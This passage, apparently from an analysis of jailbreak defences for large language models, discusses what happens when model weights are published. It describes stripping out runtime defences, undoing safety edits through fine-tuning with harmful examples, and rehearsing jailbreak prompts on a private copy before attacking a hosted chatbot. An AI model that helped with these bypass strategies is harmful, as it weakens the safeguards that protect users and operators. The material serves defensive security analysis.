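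### When anyone can download the model

Arguments based on secrecy, cost and bans all assume that the attacker has to use someone else's service. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware and make as many attempts as it allows, without an account that can be banned.

An attacker who runs the model doesn't need a jailbreak to get past SafeDecoding, EEG-Defender, RTV, ReFuse, TrajGuard or any steering vector that separate code adds, because they can leave these defences out. Their success rates therefore apply only to services whose operators keep the defences switched on.

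LED and circuit breakers change the model's weights, so they last unless further training removes them. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing how much further training would undo the LED edit. Experiments on ordinary safety training are not encouraging. Li and colleagues undid most of Llama 2's refusals by including 200 harmful examples in the training data, even with the safety layers frozen.

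Developers also have to edit a model before its first release, because someone with harmful intentions can otherwise download the unedited version. The unedited versions of Llama 2 and Mistral are already public, so a safer copy protects only the people who choose to use it.

Published weights can also weaken the defence of a hosted service. If a company offers a chatbot based on an open model, an attacker can test prompts on a private copy, where failures have almost no consequences, and send the company only the promising ones. The company would see a handful of attempts instead of thousands. Keeping the defence secret would still make the private copy a less reliable guide to which prompts will work, but price limits and bans would have much less effect.
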